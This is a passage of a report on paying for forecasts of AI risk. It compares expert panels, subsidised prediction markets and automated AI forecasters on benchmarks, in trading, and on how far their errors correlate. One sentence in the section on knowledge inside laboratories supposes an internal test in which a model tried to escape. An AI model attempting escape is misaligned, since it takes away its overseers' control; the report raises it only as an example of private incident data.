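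### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored against the outcome until 2100. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by paying forecasters for accurately predicting another group's median forecast. If the groups can't communicate, the best way to predict what a careful, well-paid group will conclude is usually to think carefully about the question, so forecasters end up doing that.

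Under this method, forecasters are also paid within weeks, whatever happens in 2100, so they have no reason to adjust their answers for what money would be worth after a catastrophe.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and others, who found that people forecast more accurately when a proper scoring rule determined their pay. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring did about as well on questions that could be checked. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that reciprocal scoring works for questions about extinction, where there is no feedback and people's initial views differ much more.

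If the XPT had paid experts to predict the superforecasters' median, an expert who thought the risk was 3% but knew the other group well would have done best to answer 0.38%. Drawing both groups at random from the same pool prevents this, but then the answer depends on who is in the pool. Publishing the results also lets people earn nearly full pay by copying last month's median, which is an easy guess at this month's.

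LEAP did not use reciprocal scoring in its first three surveys. The institute was still running experiments to choose a method of this kind.

### What a forecast costs

At LEAP's pay rates, forecasters' fees for one survey would come to about $72,700, or $12,000–14,500 a question, if all 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered. Actual fees are lower because some people skip surveys. The estimate excludes prizes, recruitment and staff, whom Open Philanthropy and the donor Craig Falls help to fund.

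Here is how that compares with other designs, counting only what the forecasters or traders receive:

| Design | Cost per question |
|---|---|
| LEAP, everyone | up to $12,000–14,500 |
| LEAP, superforecasters only | up to $830–1,000 |
| Social Science Prediction Platform, for a panel of 50 | about $400–670 |
| Good Judgment Project's elite market | about $314 |
| Rewards for posting offers on Polymarket for six months (2025 proposal) | about $5,500 |
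| LMSR that pays for $5,000 of research on a 10% risk | up to $37,000 expected |

The Social Science Prediction Platform pays each member $200 to forecast the results of roughly 15 to 25 research projects over half a year, or $8–13 per project. Putting many questions to a standing panel is much cheaper than hiring a team of superforecasters for a single problem, which Alexander estimates would cost thousands of dollars.

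The median expert on LEAP spends 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes a question, and earns the equivalent of $227 an hour. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes, earns about $56 an hour, and gives much the same answers. A sponsor on a small budget could therefore drop the experts and lose little on most questions, though it might lose more on AI capabilities, where the 2022 experts did better.

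In eight minutes, a panelist can give an opinion but can't test a model or read many accident reports. For the price of asking the full panel one question, a sponsor could pay for two $5,000 studies of the risk and have over $2,000 left, enough to ask the superforecasters to assess the findings.

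## Automated forecasters and the price of information

Markets and subsidies look expensive for AI risk mainly because someone has to spend $5,000 on research, but an AI system can now research a question for a few dollars. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch, Schwarz's company, how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7% in five minutes for $8, with 212 sources. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

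Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks AI traders could make tiny markets work. Buterin argues that they might draw fairly good information out of a market with $10 of volume, so a sponsor could afford to subsidise a huge number of small questions. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system can research a question for a few dollars.
2. Its forecast is better than the price a thin market would otherwise show.
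3. Somebody will run it and trade on the result, even for a small profit.
4. Different people's systems notice different things, so the market price is better than any one system's forecast.

The first three premises would make a thin market accurate. Without the fourth, a sponsor could run one system and read the answer.

### What changes when research costs $5

In both Kyle's model and the LMSR, the money needed to pay for research is proportional to its cost, so everything shrinks a thousandfold:

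| | Research costs $5,000 | Research costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise trading needed when s_v is $0.20 | 50,000 contracts | 50 contracts |
| Noise trading needed when research moves 5% to 8% or 2% | 333,000 contracts | 333 contracts |
| LMSR that pays for a move from 10% to 20%: b | $113,000 | $113 |
| Sponsor's maximum loss | $259,000 | $259 |
| LMSR that pays for a move from 1% to 2%: b | $1.28 million | $1,280 |
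| Sponsor's maximum loss | $5.9 million | $5,900 |

If each noise trader buys or sells 100 contracts at random, the rare-event market now needs about 11 noise traders. A small grant could cover any of the subsidies.

Cheap research also removes the conflict between paying for research and getting an accurate price. With the liquidity parameter b at $1.28 million, ten traders who all believed 2% moved the price only from 1% to 1.05%. With b at $1,280, the same ten would move it to 1.98%. Correcting the price from 1% to 2% costs about $13 in shares instead of $13,000, so it no longer takes a trading firm.

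Waiting is still a problem, because cheap research doesn't raise the return on money locked up in a five-year question.

Some thin markets already offer enough profit to cover $8 of research. In June, a trader who put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI at 5% could expect to make perhaps $320 on that contract. So either the automated systems' forecasts are close to the market price, or nobody thinks $320 is worth the trouble of running them, or their owners don't trust the forecasts enough to trade on them.

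### Level with superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main benchmark comparing automated forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half about statistics such as share prices and economic data and half from forecasting sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (0 is perfect and 1 is worst). By spring 2026 superforecasters led by 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected a tie for November. In July, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was statistically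 level with superforecasters (p = 0.41). The evidence of parity was weaker for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind (p ≈ 0.15).

The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a two-year-old human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute makes the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

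Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus reports that the ten best bots, combined, finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the spring of 2026.

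This is good evidence that a few combined AI systems forecast about as well as top humans on questions that resolve within months. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the systems may well be ahead by now.

### Level with the market

A trader makes money only when their forecast differs from the price and is closer to the truth. The evidence that automated forecasters can do this is much weaker than the evidence that they forecast well.

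On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) re-scored 423,396 of these forecasts. Of 527 forecasters, almost all AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for multiple testing, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

That standard is slightly unfair because the benchmark uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while forecasters saw a price ten days older. But Dominus also estimated the score for copying the older price, and 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better.

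ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that bigger models did no better and that superforecasters added far more information.

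So an AI system can tie with superforecasters and still add little information to prices in a liquid market. Thin markets should be easier to beat because their prices contain less information. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. This is mildly encouraging for Buterin's argument, but a proper test would need questions that hardly anyone trades.

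### Forecasting AI itself

Results on AI questions alone are scarce. Metaculus's spring tournament included some but gave no separate score for them.

The closest test is Shan, Yang and Zhao's *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026). They gave Claude the name of an AI system, some public facts and a few sample questions from a benchmark, and asked how accurate the system would be. On seven benchmarks older than Claude's training cutoff, its estimates explained 50–89% of the differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, for which Claude saw no sample questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did. The missing sample questions may explain part of the drop, but much of Claude's apparent skill seems to have been memory. Somebody betting on next month's leaderboard could do nearly as well as Claude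 by assuming that newer models score higher.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a different mistake. The question was whether any system would score 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025, a threshold the researchers had raised so that the right answer was No. GPT-5.4 found scores of about 85%, reasoned that progress had been fast, and answered Yes. LEAP's human experts tended to err the other way. This example shows that a system can find the right evidence and still extrapolate too far, but it doesn't establish a general bias.

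There is no evidence on how accurate automated forecasters are on distant questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether AI systems' calibration extends to AGI timelines. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. He didn't accept the answers, arguing that the question was unlike those the systems had been tested on. His movement is funding efforts to get such a treaty, so he has an interest in a higher estimate, but he is right that the question was different.

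### What automated traders do now

Two analyses of Polymarket explain how they identify bots, and they reach very different estimates of bot activity. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) is by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* is by Silverman, Popper and Patino for Bloomberg. This report takes Bloomberg's figures for shares of wallets and volume from BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

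| | Bitquery | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bot | Places orders in all 24 hours of some day, typically under a minute apart | Averages 50 trades per active day, or makes 1,000 in all |
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Share of wallets | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of money traded | 28% | 75% |
| Profit as a group | −$2.8 million after fees, in nine days of August | +$131 million |

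Bloomberg's 75% is probably too high because its definition includes any person who made about two trades a day for sixteen months, and Bitquery's 28% is probably too low because its definition excludes any program that pauses. The profit figures aren't comparable either, because Bitquery's cover only markets that opened and closed within the nine days, where fees were high and everyone else lost money too. Most bots lost money in both analyses.

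The bots concentrate on fast markets. Bitquery found that they did 55% of the trading in the last fifteen minutes before a market settled, and 16% when more than a week remained. Many are probably simple programs that post offers or react to price feeds without doing any research. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* describes a study that put one year's arbitrage profits at $40 million. A typical arbitrage is to buy every possible outcome for 97 cents in total and collect a dollar. This makes the prices add up to a dollar but adds no information about which outcome will happen.

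Della Vedova's work suggests that the profitable bots get their advantage from trading at better prices. According to Quantpedia, they took positions more than eight days before a market settled, compared with about three days for casual users, and this timing explains roughly 70% of their advantage.

Nobody seems to have measured whether bots narrow spreads or improve accuracy on prediction markets, though Dalen's research design could be used to do so. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey by Aldridge (2026), reports that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative in stock markets. Algorithmic trading also started a race in which firms spend money to be microseconds faster, because the first to react to news can trade against everyone else's outdated offers. An LMSR would encourage the same race, since it pays whoever corrects the price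 first.

### Language models with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed set of markets, including some on AI model rankings.

All six models lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. Those that did more research did no better. On Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets and traded for only the last month, they lost 1.1% on average. The models traded by accepting other people's offers, so they paid the spread on every trade, whereas Polymarket's most successful users tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them.

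*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes the same gap between forecasting and trading, with models that match the market's probabilities but don't break even. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports a similar result in stocks. Its agents picked the right kind of news but too late to profit from it, and the paper advises builders to rely on an advantage they can demonstrate, such as proprietary data.

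The six models lost a total of about $13,600 on Kalshi over two months, and apart from fees that money went to other traders, so they were uninformed traders during that period. Two months is a short test, and specialists may have much better systems.

### The same models make the same mistakes

The fourth premise holds only if different systems have different information, but most of them run on a handful of models trained on much the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were correlated. All three were confident and right on 27% of the questions, perhaps because they had seen the answers in training, but the results were similar when those questions were excluded.

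Correlation limits what a crowd can add. If any two forecasters' errors have correlation r, averaging n of them leaves a fraction

r + (1 − r)/n

of one forecaster's error variance. Suppose r is 0.6. Ten systems then leave 64% of the variance and a million leave 60%. Metaculus's results look like this. The best bot alone finished 4.5 points behind the professionals, teams of two to ten finished about 2 points behind, and much bigger teams did worse because they added weak bots. The author of the best open-source bot included the model Grok partly because its errors correlate less with the others'.

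A market could make a shared mistake harder to correct. Suppose bots with 90% of the money estimate a 5% chance of an AI incident, and people with the other 10%, who have read the accident reports, estimate 20%. If everyone has logarithmic utility, the price settles at 6.5%. The people who are right can expect to profit, which may encourage them to do more research, but a regulator reading the price would learn very little of what they know.

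### Knowledge inside the laboratories

A $5 forecast draws on public documents, so it can't reflect an unpublished internal test in which a model tried to escape. Many of the most valuable facts about AI incidents are private in this way. Schwarz notes in Asterisk that many markets that seem to produce new information only make private information public, and that the right insiders probably know decisively more on short-term questions.

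A subsidy sized for bots is too small to buy this knowledge. With a b of $113, an employee who can move the chance of an incident from 10% to 80% earns about $150 on average, which is a poor reward for risking their job. Bots that post offers would still lose money to insiders, so they would widen their spreads. A laboratory could run a forecaster on its own incident records, but it would then decide whether anyone else saw the forecast.

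### When everyone has the same forecast

In the example from Grossman and Stiglitz's model where the price captured 78% of what traders could learn, cutting the cost of research a thousandfold raises this to 99.98%. Trade also almost stops, because everyone ends up with nearly the same belief.

Cheap information would therefore weaken the claim that accuracy needs uninformed traders, but not the claims about trade and liquidity. Two bots that post offers around 5% and revise them when news arrives could give a very good forecast without any trades. But the bots would earn nothing, so somebody would still have to pay the small cost of running them, about $8 each time.

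### Running the forecaster without a market

A sponsor could pay that bill directly. One forecast a week for six months costs about $208, compared with $5,500 per market under the 2025 proposal to reward people for posting offers. The sponsor gets reasons and sources with the number and can ask follow-up questions. Nobody has to lock up money until 2030 or collect a payout after a catastrophe. Alexander adds that a sponsor can ask what a policy would cause without writing a contract to settle the question.

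A sponsor that doesn't know which system is best can find out by running a tournament. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $50,000 in prizes each season, which was about $168 a question in the spring, and runs a $1,000 contest every two weeks. This costs far more than a single forecast, but the sponsor can reuse the resulting ranking.

Schwarz, whose company sells automated forecasts, expects people to ask a chatbot rather than look up a market, even if the chatbot is less accurate. Schwarz still sees a use for markets, because large bets make news, and a probability that everyone has seen may influence officials more than a private conversation with an AI.

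Markets also supply prices that automated forecasters use. ForecastBench's baseline models are barely better than chance without the market price, although the better systems search for their own evidence and probably lose less accuracy without it. If sponsors stopped supporting markets because AI forecasts were cheaper, those forecasts might get worse. There are hardly any market prices for AI incidents, so a sponsor should judge a forecaster by its scores on questions that no market covers.
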